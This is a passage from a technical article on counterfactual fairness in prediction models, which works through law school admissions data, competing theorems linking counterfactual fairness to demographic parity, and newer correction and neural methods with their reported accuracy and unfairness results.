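With about 4,360 test students, an RMSE typically varies by about 0.01 from one random split to another by chance. This could explain why Full scored 0.873 in one experiment and 0.881 in the other. Comparisons within a single experiment are more precise, because all the models are tested on the same students. The gap between unaware and Full is 0.01 to 0.023 in the first five rows of the table but 0.052 in the last, where the 2023 figure for unawareness is the outlier.

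It is also surprising in theory. In the law school data, the groups with lower scores also tend to have lower first-year averages, so raw scores help to predict the gap between groups. That should give unawareness an advantage over Level 3. Unawareness can be less accurate than a fair predictor, as it was in the red car example, but there the groups differed in their features and not in their outcomes.

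One possible cause is the training method. A linear regression has an exact solution, but Rosenblatt and Witter fitted their models with Adam, which improves the weights in small steps and can stop short of the best solution. This is more likely when the inputs have very different scales, such as LSAT scores around 37 and GPAs around 3. This explanation is a guess, because their Full predictor used the same inputs and did well. The difference in Level 3's scores could also come from the definition of race. A two-valued race variable removes fewer differences between groups than one with all eight categories in the data, leaving residuals that predict more.

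Kim and Kim report a third ordering with more flexible models. With random forests, the errors were 0.71 for Full, 0.75 for Level 2 and 0.77 for unaware, so the fair Level 2 predictor beat the unaware one. This result probably doesn't hold for new students. The paper describes no separate test set, and a random forest can partly memorize the students it trains on, which is easier when each student's inferred K is nearly unique. When Duong and colleagues tested a flexible tree-based model on students it had not seen, the Full predictor's error rose from 0.870 to 0.935.

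Fair K's low accuracy is the most consistent finding, and later researchers now expect it. In 2026, Generali Lince and colleagues still describe Fair K as a baseline that sacrifices accuracy for safety.

### Keeping the order within each group

Rosenblatt and Witter also picked 40 Black male students at random and ranked them by each algorithm's predictions. The order was the same for Full, Listing 1 and Listing 2, because rescaling a group's predictions never changes the order of its members. The order changed greatly under Levels 1, 2 and 3.

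They consider this a serious flaw and propose a new requirement, preserving group ordering. If one member of a protected group does better than another under unfair conditions, that person should still do better once conditions are fair. They argue that people will more readily trust a fair algorithm if it doesn't reorder them for reasons nobody can explain.

Correcting for race and sex could put one Black man ahead of another, which may seem odd because they have the same race and sex. But people in the same group do not necessarily face the same obstacles, and different predictors can use the same scores in different ways.

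Suppose applicant P has an LSAT score 6 points above the group's average and a GPA 0.3 below it. Applicant Q, from the same group, has an LSAT score 2 points below average and a GPA 0.2 above it. With weights of 0.03 per LSAT point and 0.4 per grade point, P gets 0.06 and Q gets 0.02. A Level 2 model in which most variation in LSAT scores is luck might instead use weights of 0.02 and 1, giving P −0.18 and Q 0.16. The order changes because the models rest on different assumptions about what the LSAT measures, not because one of them treats race differently.

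Rosenblatt and Witter present a proof that counterfactual fairness can conflict with preserving the order. The proof uses two people, Teal and Lucas. The protected attribute is height, and the latent variable is charm. Exactly one of them is charming, and each is equally likely to be that person. The predictor favors charming people if they are short and charmless people if they are tall, so changing the height of both always reverses their order. But each has a one-half chance of a favorable prediction at either height, so the predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

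Silva objects that the two people's charm is linked, while counterfactual fairness deals with one person at a time. Another weakness in the example is that the probabilities match only because no recorded fact reveals who is charming, yet the predictor somehow uses charm. If charm were recorded, changing a person's height would certainly reverse their prediction, and the predictor would be plainly unfair.

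### Silva's rerun

In an appendix, Silva argues that we should expect the reshuffling. Each level uses a different part of the information in a student's record, and even the full record predicts first-year averages poorly. Predictors that use different evidence about an uncertain outcome will produce different rankings, and he would have been more suspicious if the rankings had been nearly the same.

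He reran the experiment to show that the same thing happens without counterfactual fairness. He trained a linear Full predictor on half of the students and picked 40 Black students from the other half. He then applied Listing 2 to the Full predictions and, separately, to the students' true first-year averages. Each result kept the order of its input, but the two orders had little in common. Other samples of 40 gave similar results.

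This is a strong argument against protecting the order of the Full predictions. If a predictor explains 5 percent of the variance within a group, its correlation with the true marks is only about 0.22, so preserving its order mostly preserves its mistakes. The requirement can't refer to the true order either, because no predictor can reproduce that order unless race, sex and the two scores determine the outcome exactly. Silva says it is unclear which order the definition means, and he sees no reason to follow a predictor that ranks students so poorly.

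His explanation works well for Level 2 but not for Level 3 (Fair Add). With linear regressions on the same data, Level 3 and Full always rank applicants of the same race and sex in the same order, so Level 3 already meets the requirement that Rosenblatt and Witter propose.

The reshuffling they found between Full and Level 3 must therefore come from how they built or trained their models. Given this discrepancy, Silva has good reason to write that he doesn't understand what their Level 3 is doing. Incomplete training could also have affected the Kruskal–Wallis results, because stopping a regression too early can leave part of the gap between groups in the LSAT residual. Refitting the models with exact least squares would show how much of Level 3's failure remains.

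## Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The two rescaling algorithms achieved demographic parity on the law school data. They are also counterfactually fair if *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* is right. Kusner and colleagues had already found a narrower connection between the two criteria in 2017.

### When a fair predictor must satisfy parity

By Lemma 2 in the 2017 supplement, a predictor satisfies parity if two conditions hold. First, A and X determine every background factor the predictor uses. Second, any observed features it uses are independent of A once those background factors are held fixed.

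Kusner and colleagues explain the lemma with the equation X = αA + e, where the error term e is independent of A. Given A and X, e can be calculated as X − αA. A predictor that uses only e has the same distribution in every group, because e does. If several values of e fit the same record, the predictor must use a distribution of e that depends on A, and parity no longer follows. The lemma also needs the background factors to be independent of A. This assumption is in the supplement's example but not in the formal statement.

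The lemma covers Level 3 but not Level 2, where a record does not determine the latent variable exactly. A Level 1 predictor uses no background factors, so it satisfies demographic parity if the features it uses are independent of A.

Silva later conceded that this part of the supplement should have been clearer, because it mixes the usual definition of parity with a less common one.

### Rosenblatt and Witter's two theorems

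Rosenblatt and Witter present a theorem for each direction. Both theorems assume that the latent variables are independent of the protected attributes. By definition, no arrows lead into the latent variables, and in every causal model they know of, none lead into the protected attributes either.

Their Theorem 5 goes from counterfactual fairness to parity. Suppose a predictor is counterfactually fair, and compare groups a and a′:

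1. For each record in group a, the prediction has the same distribution whether A stays at a or changes to a′. This is the definition of counterfactual fairness.
2. Average over all the records in group a. The group's actual predictions have the same distribution as those it would receive if all its members belonged to a′.
3. The latent variables have the same distribution in both groups. If the members of a belonged to a′, their predictions would therefore be distributed like those of the actual members of a′.
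4. Both groups' actual predictions must then have the same distribution, which is parity.

Nobody in this dispute rejects the theorem when the independence condition holds. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) gave a very similar proof several months earlier in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*.

Theorem 4 goes from parity to counterfactual fairness. It states that anyone can modify a predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one:

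1. Take a predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies parity, such as Listing 2.
2. Define each person's latent variable as that predictor's output: u = Ŷ′(x, a).
3. Because Ŷ′ satisfies parity, u has the same distribution in every group and meets the independence condition.
4. Let the new predictor be Ŷ = u. Changing A does not change u, so it does not change the prediction.

This modification doesn't change any predictions. An applicant who got 0.25 from Listing 2 still gets 0.25, but that number is now treated as a latent variable, u. The proof then keeps u fixed when A changes, as one would with a real background factor. But u comes from a formula applied to the applicant's record, which race may have influenced. If the applicant's race had been different, their LSAT score and GPA would be different too, and the same formula might give a different u, which the proof never calculates.

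Silva considers this another case of reification. He notes that one can always write a continuous feature X as a function of A and a variable independent of A, the person's rank within their group. This is a fact about distributions and does not make the rank a cause of X.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge part of the problem. They write that their proof uses "a trivial causal model", and they cite a result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when both the predictor and the causal model are fixed. In their own theorem, only the predictor is fixed, and the modeler can choose the causal model. On this reading, Theorem 4 is true, but it shows only that some causal model will make the predictor look fair.

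De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) prove a more rigorous version in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* and treat it as a warning. Their models match members of one group with counterparts in another, requiring only that the counterparts together have the same distribution of features as the second group. Every classifier that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair under at least one such matching.

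Suppose a law school has equal numbers of white and Black applicants. It admits the 10 percent of white applicants with the best scores and the 10 percent of Black applicants with the worst. If a counterfactual model matches admitted white applicants with admitted Black applicants, and rejected with rejected, everyone gets the same decision as their counterpart, so the school passes the test for counterfactual fairness. De Lara and colleagues call this risk "fair-washing" and argue that anyone who uses such a model must be able to justify it.

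### Silva's counterexample

Silva shows that a predictor can satisfy parity while its counterfactual fairness depends on a number that no data can reveal. Let A be a person's group, either 0 or 1. Each person has two potential scores, X₀ if A were 0 and X₁ if A were 1, but we observe only the score for their actual group. Both scores are normally distributed, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁. Their correlation, ρ, measures how strongly scoring high in one group goes with scoring high in the other. A is independent of both scores, as if assigned at random.

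The predictor standardizes each score within the person's own group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Ŷ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity for any value of ρ.

To check counterfactual fairness, take a person with A = 0 whose score, X₀, is z standard deviations above the group's mean. Their prediction is z. If A had been 1, their score would have been X₁. Among people with this X₀, X₁ has a mean of μ₁ + ρσ₁z and a standard deviation of σ₁√(1 − ρ²), by the usual formula for correlated normal variables. Standardizing X₁ gives a counterfactual prediction with a mean of ρz and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The counterfactual prediction is certain to equal z only if ρ = 1.

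The applicant from the earlier example scored 34 in a group with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 4, and the prediction is 1. The other group has a mean of 38 and a standard deviation of 6.

| ρ | Score in the other group | Prediction in the other group | Chance that it is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 41 on average, give or take 5.2 | 0.5 on average, give or take 0.87 | 72% |
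| 0 | 38 on average, give or take 6 | 0 on average, give or take 1 | 84% |

If ρ = 1, the applicant keeps the same rank and the same prediction, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0, the applicant's actual score is independent of the score they would have had in the other group, so their prediction in that group could be almost anything and would probably be lower. Both values of ρ would produce exactly the same records.

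Neither value is plausible for a real exam, where ability would presumably carry over but luck on the day might not. If ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, no fixed formula that uses only the score and the group can be counterfactually fair unless it gives everyone the same prediction.

Parity does lead to counterfactual fairness under stronger assumptions. Silva considers the equation X = A + ε and a linear predictor Ŷ = λ₁A + λ₂X. Substituting for X gives

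Ŷ = (λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂ε.

Demographic parity requires λ₁ = −λ₂, which reduces the predictor to λ₂ε, a Level 3 predictor. Silva points out that this result depends on the shared error term. It also depends on the predictor being linear. If ε has a distribution symmetric around zero, a predictor that equals ε in one group and −ε in the other also satisfies parity, but changing a person's group would reverse the sign of their prediction.

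The same reasoning applies to Rosenblatt and Witter's algorithms, Listing 1 and Listing 2. If the additive Level 3 equations were right for the law school data, a linear Full prediction minus its group average would be a weighted sum of the two error terms. These terms do not change with race or sex, so both algorithms would be counterfactually fair. Their fairness would therefore depend on the same causal assumptions as Level 3.

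The claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity still appears in recent work. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having shown it, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason. It also objects that counterfactual fairness requires a causal graph. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because demographic parity doesn't require a graph.

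### Fair predictors that violate parity

Theorem 5 fails if the inputs to a fair predictor are not independent of A. Silva gives the example of variables that already existed when A took its value. A family's wealth at a child's birth is one. Like the mother's race, it can be used in a Level 1 predictor unless the modeler treats it as protected. But wealth differs between racial groups, so predictions based on it would differ too. Fawkes and colleagues mention family education, economic status and neighborhood of birth as similar cases, and exclude race from their main analysis because of them.

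Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which permit some of A's influence, have no simple connection to parity either. The ordinary version, by contrast, can follow parity too closely. In the 1970s, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, had a lower overall admission rate than men, largely because they applied to more competitive departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in this example if there are no hidden common causes. Ordinary counterfactual fairness would therefore rule out these admissions even if every department treated men and women alike.

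Parity can also fail because of who is in the data. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are talented, and group membership has no effect on talent. Everyone in group 1 applies to law school. In group 2, all the talented people apply but only half of the others do. So 50 percent of the applicants from group 1 are talented, compared with 67 percent of those from group 2. A predictor that uses only talent is counterfactually fair, but it violates parity among the applicants.

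Suppose the school now fits a Level 3 model to these applicants. The regression would treat group 2's higher average as an effect of group membership and subtract it. The two groups would then have equal average predictions, but applicants from group 2 would get lower predictions than equally talented applicants from group 1.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that if a predictor is counterfactually fair under a standard causal model that fits the selected data, it satisfies demographic parity in those data. In a standard model, nothing influences A, and the background factors are independent of one another. But if selection has made the groups differ in other ways, no such model gives the right counterfactuals, and predictors that are truly counterfactually fair may violate parity. They argue that the standard method then achieves only parity, "with no extra causal interpretation".

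### Which group measure fits which setting

Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, depending on why A and the outcome are associated in the data. Equalized odds requires equal predictions across groups among people with the same outcome. Calibration requires the outcome to be equally common across groups among people with the same prediction.

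| Source of the association | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: A affects how the outcome is recorded | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution, but not who commits them | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome: A and Y affect who is in the data | Sick people and people of higher social status are more likely to have lab tests | Equalized odds |
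| Selection on the features: A and X affect who is in the data | A bank has repayment records only for the people who chose to use it | Calibration |

These results follow from the paths in the causal graph. In this framework, a fair predictor may use only the part of X that A does not affect. With measurement error, that part and A both influence the recorded outcome but are otherwise unconnected, so the predictor satisfies parity. With selection on the outcome, that part and A become associated, but only through the outcome. The association disappears among people with the same outcome, so the predictor satisfies equalized odds.

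The law school applicants above are an example of selection on the features. More of group 2's applicants are talented, so the predictor violates demographic parity. But if success depends only on talent, applicants with the same prediction are equally likely to succeed whichever group they belong to, so the predictor is calibrated.

Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing influences A. They also assume that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, only the part of X that A does not affect carries information about Y. Their third assumption is faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly.

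Faithfulness is hard to assume here. Silva's standardized predictor satisfies parity because subtracting μ_A cancels A's influence on X, and methods that enforce parity often create such a cancellation deliberately. Anthis and Veitch nevertheless suggest using group-fairness tools to achieve counterfactual fairness. That would be safe only if the tool removed A's influence on each person's prediction, and measuring parity cannot show whether it did. Silva names their paper as one that readers should check for gaps, though he does not say whether he found any.

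The results also fit Level 1 better than Levels 2 and 3, because the predictors in the theorem use X without A. In the red car example, Kusner and colleagues note that any such predictor is unfair unless it gives everyone the same prediction.

Anthis and Veitch tested their theory on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They assigned each person an artificial protected attribute, A, with two equally common values. For people with A = 1, they set the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8, so that A influenced one feature. They created three biased versions of the data, one for each setting in the table.

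To build a fair predictor, they trained an ordinary model on X and A. They ran it twice for each person, once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the size of each group. These were the differences between the groups, where zero means that the predictor meets the criterion:

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
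| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the only criterion close to zero is the one the theory predicts. A counterfactually fair predictor can therefore look very unfair by a measure that does not suit the setting.

The researchers also compared accuracy on the biased data and on the original, unbiased data:

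| Bias in the data | Biased data: ordinary / fair | Unbiased data: ordinary / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% / 77.0% | 80.3% / 82.0% |
| Selection on the outcome | 87.7% / 86.1% | 85.7% / 86.6% |
| Selection on the features | 86.6% / 86.6% | 87.0% / 87.0% |

With measurement error, the fair predictor is almost 6 percentage points worse on the biased data but nearly 2 points better on the unbiased data. If discrimination distorted law school grades in a similar way, the tests on those grades would overstate how much accuracy a fair predictor loses.

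However, the experiment meets the theory's assumptions by design. The artificial attribute changes only one feature and has no effect on anyone's real income. In the law school data, by contrast, race may distort the recorded grades, and applicants' race and scores may both affect who enters law school. If so, measurement error and selection on the features occur together, and by Anthis and Veitch's rules none of the three criteria would match counterfactual fairness.

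### What a parity test can show at each level

At Level 1, a predictor can fail a parity test without being unfair, because a permitted feature, such as family wealth, may differ between groups.

At Level 2, the reported average can violate parity even when the causal model is correct, so a violation doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Generali Lince and colleagues use a stricter condition, parity at each value of the latent variable, but checking it requires a model that recovers that variable.

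The test is most useful at Level 3, where a clear failure is evidence against the equations unless it comes from errors in fitting the model. But passing the test doesn't reveal the value of ρ. A school that wants only parity can rescale its predictions and skip the causal model, as Rosenblatt and Witter recommend, but one that claims counterfactual fairness also has to defend the assumption of shared error terms.

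## Do newer methods keep more accuracy than Levels 2 and 3?

Fair K gives the same prediction to any two applicants with the same inferred knowledge, even if their LSAT scores and GPAs differ in other informative ways. Several newer methods start from a model that uses the whole record, then remove the influence of the protected attribute. Most of them make smaller errors than Fair K. It is much less clear whether they improve on Fair Add, because researchers have mostly compared them with Fair K.

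### What a latent variable leaves out

Generali Lince and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme simulation. A student's ability, U, varies evenly between 0 and 1. The student belongs to one of two equally large groups, A = +1 or A = −1. The coursework score X and the later grade Y are

X = A·U + E and Y = X + a tiny error,

where E stands for everything else that affects coursework and varies evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Ability therefore raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other.

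An ordinary model that uses X has an RMSE of 0.006. Fair K uses only ability, U. At any level of ability, the average grade is U in one group and −U in the other, so Fair K predicts about 0 for everyone, and its RMSE is 0.642. But group membership does not influence E, so a fair predictor can use E. Predicting E for each student would give an RMSE of 1/√3, or 0.577, and the researchers' own method came close, at 0.585.

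Part of Fair K's disadvantage comes from predicting with U alone, which counterfactual fairness does not require. In the paper's appendix, E is a separately recorded feature, and FairLearning can use any recorded feature that A does not influence. If only the total X is recorded, a modeler who knows the equation and U can still recover E by subtraction, as in Level 3.

### Parity at each value of the latent variable

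To find the best fair predictor, Generali Lince and colleagues first restate the definition of counterfactual fairness. In their counterfactuals, a person keeps only the latent variable U recovered from their record, and the researchers redraw everything else. If the person moves from group a to group a′, the counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as the actual predictions for members of a′ with that U. If the person stays in a, it has the distribution for members of a with that U. Counterfactual fairness requires these two distributions to match, which is demographic parity among people with the same U.

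Overall parity does not ensure that a student would get the same score in either group. In the simulation, lowering every score in group +1 by 0.5 and raising every score in group −1 by 0.5 achieves overall parity, but a student with U = 0.9 and E = 0 would then get 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other.

### How to correct an existing model's scores

The method of Generali Lince and colleagues takes a trained model and adjusts its predictions, so nobody has to retrain the model. It needs each person's group and an estimate of their latent variable, but the adjustment itself doesn't use outcomes. For the law school data, it works like this:

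1. Divide the range of K into intervals of equal width.
2. Within each interval, list the model's predictions separately for each racial group.
3. For a new applicant, find the interval that contains their K and their percentile among members of their own group in that interval.
4. Look up the prediction at the same percentile in every group, and return the average of these predictions, weighted by the size of each group.

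Suppose 80 percent of students are white and 20 percent are Black. A Black applicant has a prediction of −0.30, higher than 70 percent of the predictions for Black students in the same interval. The prediction at the same percentile among white students in that interval is 0.10. The corrected prediction for both this applicant and a white applicant at that percentile is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (−0.30) = 0.02.

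This method resembles Listing 2, the rank-matching algorithm of Rosenblatt and Witter, but it compares only students with similar K and averages the groups' predictions at each percentile instead of pooling all the predictions. Averaging avoids the stretching that made Listing 2 less accurate. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, if the distributions are known exactly and no intervals are needed, the result is the most accurate predictor that meets their version of the definition.

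Wide intervals group students of different ability together as equals, while narrow ones contain too few students to estimate percentiles. The researchers give a formula for the number of intervals, which grows roughly with the cube root of the number of records. Their guaranteed upper bound on unfairness shrinks at about the same rate, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many records. In simulations, unfairness fell much faster than the bound, but it rose sharply when the smaller group made up less than 5 percent of the data.

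A school can also apply only part of the correction. Averaging the original and corrected predictions leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter as much squared error as the full correction.

### Results on the law school data

Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on Black and white students. They compared it with Fair K and with Wasserstein Fair Regression, which makes the same kind of correction without dividing students by K and so aims only at overall parity. The table gives each result as a multiple of the result for the base model, which has no fairness constraints. Unfairness is the squared distance between the groups' predictions at each value of K.

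| Method | Error (RMSE) | Unfairness at each K | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Wasserstein Fair Regression | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| New correction | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.0015 |

The new correction has almost the same error as Wasserstein Fair Regression and a tenth of the unfairness. Unfairness here is a squared distance, which makes the remaining differences look smaller than they are. Before squaring, the distance is about 30 percent of the base model's for Wasserstein Fair Regression, 10 percent for the new correction and 4 percent for Fair K.

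The new correction raises the base model's error by 5.4 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for Fair K. But in the 2017 test, Fair Add raised the Full predictor's error by only about 5 percent. The two experiments used different students and base models, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the new method is more accurate than Fair Add.

The results also depend heavily on the estimate of K, which is based partly on each student's first-year average, the outcome being predicted. The base model uses this K too, along with race and the LSAT score, so the use of the outcome affects every error in the table, not just Fair K's. The researchers then used the same K to measure unfairness. Fair K is a function of K alone, so it passes this test almost automatically, and an error in the causal model behind K would not show up in any model's unfairness score.

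### When a neural network infers the latent variable

The researchers repeated the test with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that needs no equations for the GPA or LSAT score. The encoder compresses a student's record into a single number, which replaces K, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the record from that number. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the distribution of the numbers close to a standard bell curve.

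This training doesn't stop the number from containing information about race, and it encourages the encoder to include that information if it helps to reconstruct the record. Another version therefore adds a penalty for differences between the groups' distributions of the number.

| Network | Method | Error | Unfairness at each value | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fair K | 1.003 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
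| Standard | Wasserstein Fair Regression | 1.024 | 15.5 | 0.004 |
| Standard | New correction | 1.003 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| With penalty | Fair K | 1.038 | 0.0003 | 0.009 |
| With penalty | Wasserstein Fair Regression | 1.024 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| With penalty | New correction | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

With the standard network, Fair K and the new correction lose almost no accuracy, but they leave about 70 percent of the overall gap between the groups. Both treat the inferred number as ability, so any racial information in it passes into their predictions. Wasserstein Fair Regression nearly closes the gap but has by far the worst unfairness score, 15.5 times the base model's. To close the gap, it has to give different predictions to Black and white students with the same inferred number, which raises its unfairness score. The multiple is also large partly because the base model's score was only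 0.0005.

The parity gap suggests that the method kept its accuracy in this setting because the standard network passed on information about race, although Generali Lince and colleagues describe the method as stable. With the penalty, the results look more like those based on the original K, but the new correction's advantage over Fair K shrinks to about 1 percent of the base model's error.

The advantage was larger on *Communities and Crime*, a dataset with more than 100 features. With the penalized network, Fair K raised the error by 63 percent and the new correction raised it by 32 percent, and both brought unfairness close to zero. One would expect this if a single latent variable discards more information when records have more features.

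### Earlier neural methods

CLAIRE, introduced in 2023 in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, also uses a variational autoencoder, but to create counterfactual records:

1. The encoder turns a student's scores and first-year average into a set of hidden numbers, with a penalty if these reveal the student's race.
2. The decoder produces a new record from these numbers for each race. CLAIRE repeats this 20 times per student and averages the results.
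3. A second network learns to predict the first-year average from the real scores. It pays one penalty if it represents a student and their counterfactuals differently, and another if the link between its representation and the outcome varies by race.

CLAIRE does not need the school to supply a causal model, although it still assumes that nothing influences race. On the law school data, two versions of CLAIRE had RMSEs of 0.909 and 0.910, about the same as the unaware predictor's and lower than the 0.932 of a Level 2 predictor like Fair K. Their unfairness scores, 0.019 and 0.018, were as low as Level 2's. On the Adult census data, CLAIRE predicted 78 percent of incomes correctly, while the Level 2 predictor got 74.5 percent right, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

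The fairness check used simulated students, so CLAIRE's predictions for real students may still differ by race. CLAIRE matched the Level 2 predictor's fairness score, which seems impressive because Ma and colleagues scored fairness with that predictor's own causal model. But it is hard to see how CLAIRE could be as accurate as the unaware predictor without using racial differences. Its error implies that it explains about 9 percent of the variance in first-year averages, while in the 2017 test, the part of students' scores that race and sex do not predict explained only about 3 percent.

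A later test did not reproduce CLAIRE's advantage. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared CLAIRE with Fair K and the paper's own method, EXOC. EXOC adds a latent variable that is supposed to be a cause of race and to contain the information about race that is useful for prediction. A second latent variable controls how strongly the first affects the predictions.

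| Method | RMSE | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fair K | 0.904 ± 0.005 | 5.34 ± 0.41 |
| CLAIRE | 0.910 ± 0.003 | 7.89 ± 0.50 |
| EXOC | 0.902 ± 0.005 | 4.74 ± 0.55 |

Here CLAIRE is worse than Fair K on both measures. EXOC is slightly better on both, but the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Its advantage is clearer on synthetic student data, with an RMSE of 0.874 compared with 0.894, but Tian and colleagues generated that data with an autoencoder much like CLAIRE's.

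Fair K's error varies more between papers than the errors of these methods vary within a single paper. Ma and colleagues reported an error of 0.932 for Fair K, while Tian and colleagues reported 0.904, although both used data on the same 20,412 white, Black and Asian students. A new method can therefore look better or worse depending on whose implementation of Fair K it is compared with.

EXOC's latent variable is assumed to cause race, so it also raises the same problem as the mother's race at Level 1. The definition of counterfactual fairness allows a school to use the variable, but calling it "intrinsic" does not settle whether the school should.

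EXOC has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. Doubling it on the synthetic data raised the RMSE from 0.875 to 0.909 and cut unfairness from 4.5 to 1.3, so comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) proposes comparing the methods' fairness at each level of error instead.

### Averaging actual and counterfactual predictions

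A simpler approach keeps the ordinary model and asks it for two predictions, one for the person's actual record and one for their counterfactual record. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the two:

Ŷ = P(A = a) × (prediction for the actual record) + P(A = a′) × (prediction for the counterfactual record)

The weights are the sizes of the two groups. If the person had belonged to the other group, the two records would have swapped places and the average would have been the same. The average is therefore counterfactually fair as long as the counterfactual records are right, even if the ordinary model is inaccurate.

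In the university example, the Full predictor predicts 4 for a student with U = 1 in one group and 2 for the same student in the other. If the groups are the same size, the average of the two predictions is 3 in both the actual and counterfactual worlds.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no counterfactually fair predictor can be more accurate than this average if the ordinary model is the best possible. They assume that A is independent of the background factors and that, within each group, every record corresponds to exactly one value of U.

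Under those assumptions, an ideal predictor trained on U alone would also match the weighted average, because both return the mean outcome among people with the same U, so using only latent variables need not reduce accuracy. When the ordinary model is linear and the equations are additive, averaging and Fair Add give identical predictions on the training data. Fair K's predictions differ because its single K does not capture everything in an applicant's two scores.

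Zhou and colleagues nevertheless found that averaging had the lowest error in their simulations, even when every method was given the true U and the true counterfactuals. The likely reason is limited data. A predictor trained on U alone has to learn from outcomes that also vary with A, while the ordinary model uses A as an input and can account for its effect.

### The cost that no method can avoid

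The same paper gives a formula for how much accuracy perfect counterfactual fairness must cost. For a numerical outcome, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is

Var(A) × the average over U of (mean Y in one group − mean Y in the other)²

where A takes the values 0 and 1, and the two means are for people with the same U. In the red car example, aggressive drivers have the same accident rate in either group, so the difference is zero and fairness costs nothing. In the university example, the difference is always 2. With equal groups the variance of A is 1/4, so the cost is 1/4 × 4 = 1, which matches the error of 1 per student found earlier.

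For classification with cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty on predicted probabilities, counterfactual fairness increases the loss by the amount of information that A provides about Y once U is known.

Predictions can change a lot for a minority even when the overall added error is small. Suppose 10 percent of students belong to the group that faces discrimination. The variance of A is then 0.09, so the formula gives a smaller added error, 0.36. For students with U = 1, the recorded outcome is 2 in the minority and 4 in the majority, and the fair prediction for everyone is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. This prediction differs from the recorded outcome by 1.8 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority.

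No method can reduce this minimum loss, because it depends only on how the outcome arises. Newer methods can only remove losses beyond it, such as those from Fair K's single latent variable.

### Averaging with estimated counterfactuals

Nobody knows the true counterfactual records in practice, so Zhou and colleagues also bound how much errors in estimating them can make the prediction depend on a person's group. For example, if each LSAT point changes the ordinary prediction by 0.03 and every estimated counterfactual LSAT score is within 2 points of the truth, changing a person's group changes the averaged prediction by at most 0.06.

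Estimated records may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the ordinary model can be unreliable on such records. The researchers therefore add the estimated records to the training data, each with the real person's outcome, and retrain the model before averaging.

The researchers tested this version on simulated law students, with sex as the protected attribute. A generative model trained on the real data produced each student and their counterfactual. The researchers withheld these counterfactuals from the prediction methods and used them only to measure fairness. Averaging with retraining had lower error and less unfairness than a predictor that used only U. It also did better than an earlier method that averages the two records instead of the two predictions. It still did better when they mixed each method with the ordinary model to trade fairness for accuracy. Using withheld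 counterfactuals is a stronger test than scoring a method with its own estimates, but these counterfactuals still depend on one assumed causal graph.

Generali Lince and colleagues later compared their correction with this approach, using the latent variable and counterfactuals produced by the 2024 method. The total effect in the table is the average change in a person's prediction when their group changes.

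| Method | RMSE | Total effect | Unfairness at each latent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.032 | 0.136 | 0.002 |
| Fair K | 1.095 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Averaging (Zhou and colleagues) | 1.057 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New correction | 1.038 | 0.148 | 0.001 |

The paper emphasizes that averaging loses more accuracy than its correction does. But the correction raised the total effect from 0.136 to 0.148, so by this measure the corrected model treats individuals slightly less fairly than the base model. This is partly because the two methods use different counterfactuals. Averaging keeps a person's noise fixed, while the correction redraws it and compares only distributions. The inferred latent variable was also highly clustered, which violates one of the correction's assumptions.

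If a school wants each applicant's prediction to stay the same, averaging is better here than Fair K. Both brought the total effect to zero, but averaging raised the error by 2.4 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for Fair K.

### Models trained in advance for causal fairness

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without a causal model for each new dataset. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that trains once on a huge number of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. It builds on TabPFN, an ordinary predictor of the same kind.

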